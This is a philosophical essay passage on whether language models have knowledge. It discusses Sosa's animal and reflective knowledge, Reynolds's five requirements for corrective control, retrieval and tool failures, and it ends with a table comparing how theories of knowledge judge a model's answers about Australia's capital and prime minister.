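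Some evidence suggests that models can report on their internal states. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic described experiments in which researchers added a pattern of activity representing a concept to a model's internal activity, then asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model detected the change and named the concept about 20% of the time. This is evidence of a limited and unreliable ability, but people's reports about what influences them are also unreliable, as the shoppers choosing stockings showed.

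*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) proposes that language models have a kind of animal knowledge but no reflective knowledge. On this view, they reliably transmit information that people have already justified, but have no access to the reasons it is well founded. Hila gives the example of a mathematical result, which a person knows reflectively only by following the steps of the proof, not by trusting that the proof is sound.

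The proposal is attractive, but Hila's case for animal knowledge is weak. It relies on how networks generalise from data and on their structural resemblance to brains, while Sosa's definition requires a belief that is true because of the believer's own reliable ability. The model's dependence on other people can't settle the matter, even if those who wrote and checked the texts deserve the credit for "Canberra". When a child learns the capital at school, the teacher deserves most of the credit, and the child still knows it.

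The case against reflective knowledge is also weaker than it seems. Most people have never checked why Canberra counts as the capital, and Hila accepts that people have to trust one another for most of what they believe, but they can assess their sources. Hila says that models can't evaluate evidence, but the effect of authoritative sources on GPT-4o's confidence suggests that even some older models could do so to a degree. Whether any model has a justified view of its own reliability is still an open question.

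*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) applies Sosa's distinction to science and argues that results passed only among machines reach at most the animal grade of knowledge. To go beyond that grade, someone must also have a view of how the machines selected the results. The paper contrasts Sosa's account with Linda Zagzebski's, on which knowledge comes from acts of intellectual virtue and requires a desire for contact with reality. On her account, a model that is never wrong but has no such desire would not have knowledge.

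### Inherited corrections and live ones

When a textbook's author corrects a mistake, later texts repeat the correction, and a model trained on them is more likely to get the answer right. Reynolds calls the result "derivative answerability". It depends on the purpose of the earlier corrections. Propagandists also revise their work, but to persuade people, so a model trained on propaganda inherits the effects of revisions that weren't aimed at accuracy.

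Some developers train models with automatic checkers that compare answers with an independent standard, such as whether a program passes its tests. These checks correct mistakes during training. Afterwards, a model that learned arithmetic this way may be very good at sums, but it still has no way to find out a figure published today.

A system needs what Reynolds calls corrective control to correct new mistakes. We can apply its five requirements to a system that combines a language model with a search tool. Suppose Australia has a new prime minister and a user asks who it is.

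1. *Access:* news of the change reaches the records that the system searches.
2. *Detection:* the system can register that a record disagrees with the answer it would have given.
3. *Independence:* the record doesn't just repeat the model's own mistake, as it might if another model had written it from the same old texts.
4. *Attribution:* the disagreement is specific enough to show what has to change.
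5. *Uptake:* the new name replaces the old one in the answer, in time to be useful.

All five requirements have to work together. Reynolds imagines a thermometer whose monitor correctly raises an alert whenever the readings drift, but everyone ignores the alerts. This arrangement meets the first four requirements without correcting the drift.

Retrieval, which adds documents from a search to a model's input, can fail in similar ways. The index may be out of date, the search may return half a record, or the passage may share words with the question without answering it. The system has then consulted a source without learning anything relevant.

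Reynolds predicts that each addition will help only with certain tasks. Retrieval should help a medical system with questions about published guidelines, but not with a patient's current blood pressure, which someone has to measure. A camera gives a system something to perceive, but doesn't supply calibrated measurements. Asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer may catch a reasoning error, but can't reveal that a country's capital has moved. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that since 2023, models have begun to handle more than text and are more often built into systems with tools, so the octopus is now a poor comparison for many of them.

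However, adding a tool doesn't always make an answer better founded. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) criticises designs that blur the line between observing something and generating a claim about it. Suppose a model uses a "research tool" that is really another language model answering from memory. If the first model treats the reply as a finding, the reply gains authority but is no better connected to the facts. The paper compares this to a Gettier case, since the tool may be right only by luck.

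Corrections may also be short-lived. After a user corrects a model's mistake, the model may answer correctly for the rest of the conversation but repeat the mistake with the next user, unless the system stores the correction and uses it later.

Corrective control doesn't seem necessary for knowledge, since the scientist in Antarctica knows the capital of Australia without being able to check it. But it affects how much a system can know and for how long. Without a live source of information, a model's beliefs about stable facts may remain safe for years, while its beliefs about officeholders or prices soon stop being safe.

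### What the theories say

The table assumes that the model has beliefs about the world and that its answers are true. If Ruyant's view also holds for the model's internal states, the model could at best know what would be appropriate to write.

| Theory of knowledge | Australia's capital, from training alone | The current prime minister, from training alone | The current prime minister, with a working search tool |
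|---|---|---|---|
| True belief (the weak sense) | Knows | Knows | Knows |
| Reliable process | Knows, if the process is recalling well-documented facts | Does not know, once the training text is too old to be a good guide | Knows |
| A guarantee of truth (Armstrong, Dretske) | Knows only if we can ignore the chance of a recent move | Does not know | Knows only if we can ignore the chance of errors in the records |
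| Nozick's conditions | Probably does not know | Does not know | Knows, if it would also stand by the answer |
| Safety | Knows | Does not know, if the office could easily have changed hands | Knows |
| A capacity that serves an animal's needs (Kornblith) | Doubtful, because a model has no obvious needs | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Sosa's animal knowledge | Knows, if the ability counts as its own | Does not know, if it is right by luck | Knows, on the same condition |
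| Sosa's reflective knowledge | Only with a justified view of its own reliability | Does not know | Only with a justified view of its own and the tool's reliability |
| Intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | Does not know, without a desire for contact with reality | Does not know | Does not know, for the same reason |
| Grasp of reasons (Brandom) | Only if it can take part in giving and asking for reasons | Does not know, if it is just guessing | On the same condition as for the capital |
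| Accessible grounds (internalism) | Does not know, unless it can access grounds for the answer | Does not know | May know, if it can use the record as a reason |

A search tool makes the most difference to the internalist's verdict. When a model answers from training alone, whatever supports the answer lies in texts it can no longer consult. After a search, the record is in the text the model is working from, so the model can quote it, compare it with other records and check its date. An internalist could still deny that the model has a reason, for instance because nothing in it understands the record, but that objection is about understanding rather than access to evidence.
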